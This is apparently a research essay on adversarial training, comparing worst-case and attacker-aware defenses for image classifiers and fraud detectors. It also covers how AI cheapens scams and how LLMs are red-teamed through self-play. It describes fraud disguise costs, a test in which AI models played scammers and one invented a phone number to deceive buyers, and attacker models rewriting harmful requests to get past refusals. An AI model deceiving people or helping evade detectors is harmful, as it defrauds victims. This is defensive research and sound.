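*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already modeled spam detection as a game in which the filter and the spammer each had their own costs. Its filter, however, was a much simpler classifier than a neural network.

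A defender who doesn't know the attacker's utility can use its own cost matrix for both its loss and the attacker's objective, as cost-sensitive robustness does. This is still worst-case training, but with a more accurate loss. It also caps the defender's cost whatever the attacker wants. In the example, the insurer should choose classifier A if it thinks the chance of facing the saboteur instead of the clinic is above about 47%.

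A zero is riskier in the attacker's matrix than in the defender's. If an error really does the defender no harm, the defender can safely ignore it even if every attacker wants it. But a zero in the attacker's matrix is only the defender's belief about the attacker, and if that belief is wrong, the model may be unprotected against an error that the defender cares about a lot.

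## How much of the lost accuracy comes from the imagined attacker

Worst-case training makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another for the worst case, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93.1% to 79.8%. This loss of 13.3 points can matter more than the attacks. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) points out that a self-driving car mostly meets ordinary street signs, so its designer may be tempted to give up on robustness.

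According to the third premise of the argument against worst-case training, clean accuracy falls because the defender prepares for the wrong attacker. But even if the attacker did want to maximize the defender's loss, accuracy could fall for at least four other reasons: some useful features may be easy to alter, the training set may be too small, the training methods may be poor, or the set Δ of allowed changes may be too large.

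### The trade-off on current benchmarks

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a model's errors under attack into two parts:

attacked error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of pictures that the model gets right until an attacker alters them. Worst-case training greatly reduces the boundary error but usually increases the clean error.

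*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the increase by comparing 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

| Benchmark and limit on changes | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average attacked accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, a total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
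| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related network because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact design. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The averages include models from as early as 2018, but newer models still lose accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, from 2024, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under attack, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy.

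Smaller networks do worse. An 18-layer network trained with a method from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) has an accuracy of 82.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 51.0% on attacked ones. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own solution with nine others from the previous five years.

### Useful features that are easy to alter

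In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue that the trade-off may be unavoidable, and prove that it is unavoidable in a simple model. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. It has one reliable feature, which equals the class with probability p and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

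Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only about 51% of the time, but the sign of the weak features' average matches it 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a model that relies on the weak features.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the weak features' mean from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is therefore right 95% of the time, whether or not anyone attacks.

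No classifier can combine the advantages of both. An attacked input of class +1 whose reliable feature is correct looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it can't get both right. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the second only 5% of unaltered ones, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% costs 19 points of attacked accuracy. The theorem says that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has attacked accuracy of at most

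δ × p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data can't raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built using the exact probabilities.

### When only one class attacks

The theorem assumes that inputs of both classes may be attacks. The following variant is a new calculation based on the same model, not a result from the paper. Suppose that only class −1 attacks, as when fraudsters disguise themselves as honest customers but honest customers never disguise themselves as fraudsters. The defender can then use this rule:

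1. If the average of the weak features is negative, choose class −1.
2. If it is positive, follow the reliable feature.

The first step is safe because honest inputs almost never have a negative average. The second step is needed because a positive average may come from an honest input or a disguised one.

To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the average of the weak features as always correct before an attack and always wrong after one. When nobody attacks, the rule gets every input of class −1 right and a share p of class +1. When class −1 attacks, the defender has to rely on the reliable feature for both classes. The two accuracies are

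clean accuracy = ½ × 1 + ½ × p = (1 + p)/2

attacked accuracy = ½ × p + ½ × p = p

| Classifier, with p = 0.95 | Nobody attacks | Only class −1 attacks | Both classes attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the weak features | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Uses only the reliable feature | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Uses the two-step rule | 97.5% | 95% | 47.5% |

With the actual bell curves for d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the rule is about 97.4% accurate when nobody attacks and 94.9% accurate when only class −1 attacks. The last column agrees with the theorem, which caps accuracy under attack at 19 × 2.5%, or 47.5%, for a classifier with 97.5% clean accuracy.

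The two-step rule is the best available to a defender who wants to keep attacked accuracy at 95%. Disguised inputs of class −1 have the same weak features as honest inputs, so only the reliable feature can tell them apart. The defender must follow that feature whenever the weak average is positive, which misclassifies 5% of honest inputs.

Knowing which class attacks therefore reduces the loss of clean accuracy from 5 points to 2.5, so half of the loss in this model comes from the assumed goal. This share depends on how common the attacking class is. If that class makes up 20% of inputs, knowing the goal recovers only a fifth of the loss.

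All of the improvement comes from members of the attacking class who haven't disguised themselves. The classifier still rejects 5% of honest customers, so a bank that worried mainly about false alarms would gain nothing from the two-step rule.

### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that training on altered pictures can make a model less accurate, even when the pictures are labeled correctly and a perfectly robust classifier exists. They illustrate this with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features.

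In a simplified version of their example, the true rule is y = x₁, and a second feature, x₂, is irrelevant. The original training data contain no information about either feature, so a learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to zero. After one correct example is added, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 1, the smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½, so the learner wrongly treats x₂ as relevant. If x₂ usually varies three times as much as x₁, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. This happens even though the added example is correct, because there are too few other examples to show that x₂ is irrelevant.

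More data should solve this problem, and in experiments on CIFAR-10 the loss of clean accuracy did shrink as the training set grew. The experiments also tested a way to use unlabeled pictures. An ordinary network first guesses the labels of 500,000 extra pictures, and worst-case training then uses these along with the original ones.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
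| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Worst-case | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Worst-case, with extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of accuracy lost to worst-case training. They also helped ordinary training, so it is fairer to compare the two networks that had them. Those networks differ by 4.6 points, so the extra data eliminated about 40% of the original loss. The attacker's assumed goal was the same throughout.

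Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that with very few training pictures, worst-case training sometimes improved clean accuracy, and that the loss appeared only as they added more. The two findings are compatible if the loss first grows with the size of the training set and later shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a theoretical model in which this happens.

### Training methods that don't generalize

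Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not inherent in real pictures. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, every test picture was at least 0.220 away from the nearest training picture of a different class, while a typical attack can change each pixel by at most 0.031. If classes are this far apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust, because the attack is too small to bring another class closer.

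Building this classifier would require every picture a class could contain, and no training set has them all. The separation is also a weaker property than it sounds, because two CIFAR-10 pictures count as far apart if even one of their 3,072 pixel values differs enough. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the data. In the tasks it constructs, the sign of one feature always gives the correct label, so a model can reach perfect clean accuracy without learning what it would need to resist attacks.

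Yang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that training methods cause some of the lost accuracy. Their worst-case-trained network got 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures right but only 83.5% of new ones, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary network. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout requires no knowledge of what attackers want, yet it raised clean accuracy to 85.2%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it raised one robust network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its attacked accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

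### Allowing changes that are too large

The loss also depends on how much the defender lets the imagined attacker do. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different limits on the change to each pixel value:

| Limit during training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No changes | 92.2% |
| 2/255 | 89.6% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% |

A defender who assumes changes of 8/255 when real attackers can manage only 4/255 gives up about 7 points of clean accuracy unnecessarily. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports a more extreme example, in which an existing method switched to a limit of 10/255 partway through training. Its clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while its accuracy against attacks of the usual size rose by only 0.2 points.

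Even 8/255 may be too much for such small pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a clean accuracy of 93.7% and an attacked accuracy of 73.7%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 altered pictures the network got wrong. Based on these attempts, the researchers judged 727 pictures invalid, meaning that the original object was no longer recognizable. Some of them now showed an object of a different class. Training a network to give such a picture its original label teaches it something false, and preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can produce these pictures too.

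The causes overlap, so their shares of the loss don't have to add up to 100%. In the model with one reliable feature, the defender loses accuracy only if the attacker can reverse the weak features and there is reason to expect attacks from both classes. If the attacker could shift each feature by only half of η, a defender with enough weak features could keep using them and lose almost nothing. Limiting the attacker to smaller changes would then recover nearly all of the loss, and giving it a narrower goal would recover half, but doing both can't recover more than the whole loss.

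### Clean accuracy after strategic training

Strategic training changes the assumed goal while leaving the set of allowed changes alone. Its effect on clean accuracy can be expressed as the share of the loss it recovers:

share recovered = (strategic − worst-case) / (ordinary − worst-case)

The table below gives the clean accuracies that Ehrenberg and colleagues report, with the share recovered in parentheses. Semantic attackers want errors between similar classes, such as a cat labeled "dog", and anti-semantic attackers want errors between dissimilar ones, such as a cat labeled "truck". VGG is an older image network, and ViT (vision transformer) is a more recent one. The ResNet18 scores for road signs come from runs with equal batch sizes.

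| Pictures and network | Ordinary | Worst-case | Semantic | Anti-semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.1% | 79.8% | 78.9% (−7%) | 85.1% (40%) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 89.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% (21%) | 80.3% (59%) |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 77.5% | 53.1% | 58.1% (20%) | 65.3% (50%) |
| Road signs, ResNet18 | 96.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% (−58%) | 92.2% (23%) |
| Road signs, VGG | 95.1% | 80.5% | 82.4% (13%) | 88.2% (53%) |
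| Road signs, ViT | 90.7% | 79.4% | 80.2% (7%) | 83.5% (36%) |

Training with the knowledge that the attacker wanted distant errors recovered between 23% and 59% of the accuracy lost to worst-case training. When the attacker wanted nearby errors, the same approach recovered at most 21%, and both ResNet18 networks were less accurate than after worst-case training. One of them recovered −58%, a figure that is large partly because worst-case training had lowered that network's accuracy by only 5.7 points.

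These results also help explain the gains in attacked accuracy from the previous section. The table below divides the CIFAR-10 ResNet18's errors into those it makes on unaltered pictures and those the attack adds.

| Attacker and training | Clean error | Added by the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-semantic attacker, worst-case training | 20.2% | 12.4% | 32.6% |
| Anti-semantic attacker, strategic training | 14.9% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
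| Semantic attacker, worst-case training | 20.2% | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic attacker, strategic training | 21.1% | 26.4% | 47.5% |

Of the 6 points gained against anti-semantic attackers, 5.3 came from fewer ordinary mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs. The network became barely harder to attack. With semantic attackers, the attack did less damage, but ordinary mistakes became slightly more common. This fits the idea that a network can keep using details such as fur only if the attacker has no reason to fake them.

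### How much of the recovery comes from the goal

The 40% figure for ResNet18 is uncertain for two reasons. Other results in the same paper put the worst-case-trained network's clean accuracy at 81.7% instead of 79.8%, which would reduce the share recovered to 30%. Strategic training also replaced 10% of its attacks with attacks on a random target, which Ehrenberg and colleagues added because they helped, mostly with clean accuracy. Worst-case training didn't include these attacks, so they may account for some of the recovered accuracy.

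A side experiment suggests that such details can matter more than the attacker's goal. The attacker had two targets for each class and preferred one. When both attacks failed, the training program normally kept the failed attempt on the preferred target, and the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 73.7%. Using a worst-case attack instead raised clean accuracy to 82.4%. The attacker had the same goal in both cases, yet the 8.7-point difference is larger than the 5.3 points that anti-semantic training gained.

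Training against attackers with a single target per class gives even less consistent results. It recovered 81% of the lost accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 90.6%, but only 21% for VGG. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet18 trained this way was right 53.9% of the time on unaltered pictures, slightly less than after worst-case training, and 76.4% of the time on attacked ones. The attack probably made the classifier more accurate because the network had learned to recognize the attack itself. If the attacker always tries to turn cats into frogs, faint traces of a frog are a clue that the picture shows a cat, which unaltered pictures lack.

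The anti-semantic results on CIFAR-100 are also hard to interpret. With 100 classes in 20 groups, this attacker wants about 95% of all confusions, so it is almost a loss-maximizing attacker. Strategic training improved the ResNet18's attacked accuracy by only 0.6 points, but its clean accuracy rose from 55.5% to 62.6%, recovering 38% of the lost accuracy. Perhaps preventing the few confusions this attacker doesn't want, such as one kind of flower for another, lowers clean accuracy the most. Or perhaps much of the gain came from the training procedure.

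A defender can also raise clean accuracy without knowing anything about the attacker. When Tsipras and colleagues left half the pictures in each training batch unaltered, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, and accuracy under attack fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. Anti-semantic training raised clean accuracy by about as much but reduced accuracy against a loss-maximizing attacker by much more, from 45.5% to 33.4%, although the two experiments used different networks. Most of the benefit of anti-semantic training against anti-semantic attackers came from fewer ordinary mistakes, so a network trained on mixed batches might do nearly as well against them.

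The attacker's assumed goal can therefore plausibly explain up to about half of the lost clean accuracy when real attackers want distant errors, and little or none when they want nearby ones. Half is a generous estimate because it attributes everything that strategic training changed to the goal. After anti-semantic training, the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 was still 8 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary network, and the goal can't explain that remaining loss.

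A better experiment would separate the goal from the other causes in three steps:

1. Train every network with the same program, batch size, random targets and rule for failed attacks, and change only the table of errors the attacker wants. One table should include all 90 confusions on CIFAR-10. If the network trained on it has a different clean accuracy from an ordinary worst-case-trained network, the difference comes from the procedure.
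2. For each table, train several networks with different shares of unaltered pictures. Then compare the clean accuracy of networks that do equally well against the same anti-semantic attacker. This prevents a network from looking better just because its training was less cautious.
3. Repeat the comparison with the 500,000 extra pictures and with a limit of 4/255.

The experiment would be feasible, since each strategic training run on CIFAR-10 took Ehrenberg and colleagues about two hours with a ResNet18, though training on the extra pictures would take longer. If the shortage of data is the main problem, the benefit of knowing the attacker's goal should shrink as the training set grows. If worst-case training instead makes networks give up useful features that the real attacker would never alter, the benefit should remain however much data the defender has, as it does in the model where only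 one class attacks.

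## Fraudsters who attack only when it pays

A fraud detector, like a spam filter, can err on a hostile input only by accepting it. Fraudsters still behave differently from the loss-maximizing attacker, because they have to pay for their disguises and some fraudulent payments earn them more than others.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, adapted worst-case training to attackers like these. Their detectors work on tables in which each row describes a customer or a transaction, and each column gives a feature such as the amount or the type of card. A cap on the size of the change, like the one for pixels, makes little sense here, because a change such as switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price but no clear size.

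### A separate budget for each payment

Let g be what the attacker gains if the detector accepts the payment, and let c be the total cost of the features the attacker alters. The attacker goes ahead only if

g − c ≥ τ

where τ, the margin, is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. If the alterations don't affect the gain, this is the same as c ≤ g − τ, so each payment has its own budget for disguises. Kireev and colleagues call this attacker utility-bounded. Their cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every payment, whatever it is worth. Unlike the penalty for altering spam, these costs are in dollars, so the defender can compare them directly with the gain.

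In one example from Kireev and colleagues, a fraudster with a $267 payment changes the card type for $20, the email address for $0.50 and the billing country for $14. The disguise costs $34.50 and leaves a profit of $232.50. On a $28 payment, the fraudster would lose $6.50 by using the same disguise.

The next table compares a $200 payment with a $2,000 one. The first two costs come from the paper's payment experiment, and the other two are invented. A fraudster who insists on a profit of at least $50 has a budget of $150 for the smaller payment and $1,950 for the larger one.

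| Disguise | Cost | Profit on $200 | Profit on $2,000 | Within a uniform budget of $500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New email address | $0.20 | $199.80 | $1,999.80 | Yes |
| New payment card | $20 | $180 | $1,980 | Yes |
| Established customer account | $300 | −$100 | $1,700 | Yes |
| Forged identity documents | $900 | −$700 | $1,100 | No |

A defender who trains with a budget of $500 for every payment prepares for a fraudster who spends $300 to steal $200. The detector learns to give less weight to account history even on small payments, where a long history is good evidence of an honest customer. The defender also leaves the $2,000 payment open to forged documents, which would earn the fraudster $1,100.

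No other uniform budget solves the problem, because any budget of $300 or more includes the attack that loses money, and any budget below $900 excludes one that makes money.

### Training with individual budgets

To train against the utility-bounded attacker, the defender solves

min over f of E[ max over δ of loss(y, f(x + δ)) ], where the change δ costs at most max(0, g − τ)

The inner step still searches for the change that maximizes the defender's loss. The attacker's profit motive affects only how much they can spend, so this is worst-case training with a different set Δ for each example. A payment worth less than τ gets no protection, because under the model no attacker would disguise it.

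Finding the most effective disguise a fraudster can afford is slow when many features are categorical. For testing, Kireev and colleagues use an attack that changes one feature at a time, choosing whichever change lowers the fraud score most per dollar. This takes one to ten seconds per example, which is too slow for training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

During training, the program can therefore use mixtures of categories. If a new card costs $20, a payment that is half Visa and half Mastercard costs $10. The limit still allows every disguise a fraudster could afford, but it also allows some records that nobody could submit, so the training is more cautious than the formula requires. The published algorithm also alters honest customers' records, although they have no reason to imitate fraudsters.

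The training needs a model whose loss changes smoothly with its inputs, such as the neural network TabNet, so it doesn't work for XGBoost, a popular model based on decision trees. Without any defense, XGBoost was 83% accurate on payments and TabNet 77%, so a company that switched from XGBoost to TabNet to use this training would start with accuracy about six percentage points lower.

### Twitter bots, card payments and home loans

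Kireev and colleagues ran their experiments on three public datasets. They based some costs on darknet prices and simply assumed others.

| | Twitter bots | Card payments | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,400 accounts | About 600,000 payments | 300,000 applicants |
| Attacker | Bot owner who buys accounts and interactions | Fraudster who changes card, email or device | Applicant who wants a loan approved |
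| Gain | Number of followers | Amount of the payment | Amount of the loan |
| Costs | $0.025 to $2 per change | $0.10 for a device, $0.20 for an email domain, $20 for a card | $0.10 for the hour of application, up to $1,000 for a fake diploma and $10,000 for each step up in credit score |
| Clean accuracy, no defense | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Clean accuracy without the alterable features | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |

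The last row describes the simplest defense, which is to delete every feature the attacker can alter. For Twitter bots, this lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so Kireev and colleagues didn't test adversarial training there. On home loans, the resulting model is nearly useless because its accuracy is close to the 50.1% of a trivial baseline.

Before adding any defense, they measured how often their attack succeeded with different budgets. The figures below are averages over three kinds of model.

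| Attacker's budget | Success on card payments | Success on Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for payments, $1,000 for bots | 45.3% | 80.2% |
| $30 for payments, $10,000 for bots | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| No more than the gain | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| Unlimited | 68.2% | 87.0% |

An attacker with unlimited money could disguise 87% of the Twitter accounts, but only about a quarter of those attacks would be profitable. A defender who looked only at the 87% would greatly overestimate the danger from profit-seekers. The size of this gap depends on how the gain is valued, and subtracting dollars from followers values each follower at a dollar. For payments, most of the possible attacks were also profitable. The average profit from a successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

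Kireev and colleagues then trained TabNet against each kind of attacker and tested it against both.

| Training | Data | Against a cost-bounded attacker | Against a utility-bounded attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One budget for all | Payments | Stops attacks up to the assumed budget | Helps, but at $30 it costs so much accuracy that deleting the alterable features is better |
| One budget for all | Home loans | Stops attacks up to the assumed budget | Barely better than no defense, and sometimes worse |
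| Individual budgets | Payments | Better than no defense | Attacks succeed only for attackers who accept a profit below the τ used in training |
| Individual budgets | Home loans | Better than no defense | Fewer successful attacks and less profit |

Training with individual budgets consistently left profit-seeking attackers less profit for the same clean accuracy. On home loans, it cut the attackers' success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy, even when the defender set τ at $1 million and so protected only the largest loans. Against cost-bounded attackers, uniform training did better when the attackers had small budgets, while training with individual budgets did better when they had the largest budgets.

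Uniform training with a budget of $4,000 increased the attacker's profit on home loans compared with no defense. This is the most surprising result, because worst-case training is supposed to err on the side of safety.

### Too large for some attacks and too small for others

The prices help explain these results. A uniform budget of $10 never covers a new card, even on a $2,000 payment, while a budget of $30 covers one on every payment, even those worth less than the card. Individual budgets let the detector keep relying on the card type when the payment is too small to justify buying a new card.

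On home loans, the uniform budgets were mostly too small. The largest that Kireev and colleagues list is $10,000, which buys one step up in credit score, while the average profit from a successful attack on an undefended model was $400,000 to $600,000. Utility-aware training with τ at $300,000 would give a $900,000 loan a budget of $600,000. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having larger budgets rather than from varying them between applicants. Testing a uniform budget of several hundred thousand dollars would help separate the two explanations.

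The reported increase in profit also depends on Kireev and colleagues' choice to average profit over successful attacks only. Suppose nine attacks earn $100 each and one earns $1,100, for an average of $200. If a defense blocks five of the $100 attacks, the average rises to $300, but the total falls from $2,000 to $1,500. The uniform defense may have had a similar effect on home loans. It would still be a poor defense, since it left the most profitable attacks in place, but the lender wouldn't necessarily lose more than before.

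Accuracy has a similar problem. Only 3.5% of the payments in the original data are fraudulent, so a detector that accepted everything would be right 96.5% of the time. The experiment's 75.5% accuracy probably comes from a sample with far more fraud. At a real payment company, nearly all the lost accuracy could come from refusing honest customers' cards, and the experiment doesn't report those errors separately.

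### When the defender misjudges costs or gains

Kireev and colleagues argue that the defender doesn't need to know the exact price of each disguise, only a lower bound. A detector that resists every disguise attackers could afford at the lower-bound prices also resists attackers who face higher prices, because they can afford fewer disguises.

By the same reasoning, the defender needs an upper bound on gains, which may be harder to find. A payment can be worth more to the attacker than its amount. A fraudster may make a $1 purchase to check that a stolen card works before buying something expensive. A defender who sets the gain at $1 would leave that payment almost unprotected.

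Small errors in the estimated cost of an attack can also have large effects. Suppose every fraudster stands to gain $200, and we estimate that a successful disguise costs $201. We would then expect nobody to attack. But if the true cost is 1% lower, at $198.99, every attack makes a profit of about a dollar, and a fraudster who accepts any profit will go ahead. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove that, for a broad class of costs, even a slight misestimate can make a classifier's accuracy trivial in the worst case. They recommend choosing a set of plausible costs and preparing for the most damaging one, much as strategic training does with a set of possible goals.

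The formula for individual budgets also assumes that disguising a payment doesn't change how much the fraudster gains from it. When Kireev and colleagues let fraudsters raise the amount of a payment, the utility-aware defenses still beat having no defense, but training with a larger margin τ no longer consistently gave less protection. Some models trained with a large τ resisted attacks better than models trained with a small one.

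In accounting fraud, the alteration itself may be the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) looked for changes to company accounts that would both raise reported earnings and lower a fraud score. In about half of the company years, its attack could inflate earnings by as much as 200% while lowering the fraud score by an average of 15%. An attacker like this has no fixed g from which to calculate a budget.

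### Which disguises are possible

Recent work on tabular data focuses more on what attackers can alter than on what they gain. A program that alters a loan application as it would a photograph may produce a record with half a home or with monthly payments that don't match the loan. The 2025 review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* cites one report in which up to 99% of the generated records contained such errors.

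Discarding impossible records after an attack can make a detector look much safer than it is. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tried this on data from the lending platform Lending Club and found an average of only 3.7 valid records that fooled the model. With the same limit on the size of the changes, it found 2,832.3 when the rules were built into the attack and only fields under the borrower's control could be altered. On the card-payment data that Kireev and colleagues also used, enforcing the rules increased the number of valid attacks, but restricting the attacker to fields a fraudster controls reduced it again.

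Zeng and colleagues use the same limit for every record, in standardized units instead of dollars. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real attacker's costs by penalizing both the number of altered features and the size of the changes. Its measure is calculated automatically, so nobody has to look up darknet prices. But it doesn't account for the difference in price between a $0.20 email address and a $20 card, and it can't show whether an attack would be profitable.

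Ordinary adversarial training also has good evidence behind it in finance, despite its uniform limits. It was the strongest defense Zeng and colleagues tested. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (2023) reports that its version for fraud detection prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7% when nobody attacked. If those percentages are on the same scale, the training is worthwhile when the chance of such an attack is above roughly 19%.

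However, the protection may not extend to other attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found that loan models trained on one kind of gradient-based attack resisted similar attacks well but gained little protection against random corruption of the data. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more balanced protection and preserved accuracy on unaltered applications.

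### Cheaper attacks

A lower bound on costs is safe only while it remains a lower bound, and AI is making several kinds of fraud cheaper. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the economics with a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of developing it

Suppose an attack on a small shop's customers would earn $5 from each of 10,000 people but cost $100,000 to develop. The attacker would lose $50,000. If an AI system cut the development cost to $10,000, the attacker would make $40,000. Small companies that were never worth attacking may therefore need defenses, even if criminals' goals haven't changed.

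AI didn't make every attack cheaper in tests by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues. Searching half a million emails for passwords and other secrets cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable language models and $1.50 with an existing tool. The language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as the existing tool, so using it would pay only if the additional passwords were worth more than the extra cost.

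AI has made it very cheap for scammers to hold conversations with potential victims. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) asked ten AI models to play a seller who offers free furniture and collects a delivery fee of $70, or $35 in advance. The same models played the buyers. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance, and running both sides cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. Real people may be much harder to fool than simulated buyers, but a scammer who collected $35 from one person in 2,300 would still cover the cost of the AI.

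AI can also produce some disguises with almost no effort. The most cautious buyers in Squire's test wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found. One model, Kimi, invented a phone number in 16 of those conversations, and the buyer paid every time. A fraud detector would have the same weakness if it accepted a phone number without checking it.

Some scams still rely on human labor. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that about 87% of the workforce in romance scams handles scripted text conversations, which AI could take over at lower cost. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 mentioned using AI in their daily work, but none reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people.

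Identity checks can keep costs up after conversation becomes cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. If the furniture scammer needed a new account for every conversation, they would break even with one payment in about 127 conversations at the American price and one in seven at the Japanese price.

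These prices also show how easily assumptions about costs can be wrong. Kireev and colleagues put the cost of changing a phone number on a loan application at $10, the price of a SIM card. If the lender only checks that the applicant can receive a code, a fraudster could instead buy a verification at the American price, for about a fortieth as much.

As altering records becomes cheaper, profit-seeking fraudsters can afford more of the changes that worst-case training prepares for. If every alteration in the experiments were free, the defender could still remove the features that fraudsters can alter. Accuracy on unaltered records would then fall by 7 points for card payments and 12.4 for home loans. The payment company would still have a usable detector, but the lender's would be little better than guessing.

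## Attackers who want a specific harmful answer from a language model

A fraudster profits only if the detector accepts the payment. Similarly, someone who asks a language model for help with a crime needs an answer good enough to use. But a language model can reply with any text, so many of its possible failures would not help this person.

The developer of a chatbot wants it to help with harmless requests and to decline harmful ones. The values below are invented.

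| Request | Model's reply | Defender's loss | Worth to a loss-maximizing attacker | Worth to someone who wants a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Needless refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Gibberish | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loss-maximizing attacker gains from all four failures, while the person who wants a harmful answer gains from only one. This matters when developers train a model against a second language model that plays the attacker. If the attacker model is rewarded as much for nonsense as for a harmful answer, it may learn to make the defender produce nonsense, and the defender then gets little training in declining harmful requests. Two papers from 2026 differ on whether to model this conflict as a zero-sum game.

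### A zero-sum game with a safety theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to disguise its purpose, and the defender replies. A separate judge model scores the exchange, and the attacker's reward for the outcome is the negative of the defender's.

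Their theorem concerns a simplified version of the game. An unsafe reply gives the defender −1, a safe reply gives at least 0, and a bare refusal gives exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. If the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender would give an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1.
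2. In equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's average reward must be −1.
3. But the defender could refuse everything and get 0. It would gain by switching, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

This is the worst-case floor again. Refusing everything guarantees 0, so the defender's equilibrium strategy in this zero-sum game must guarantee at least that.

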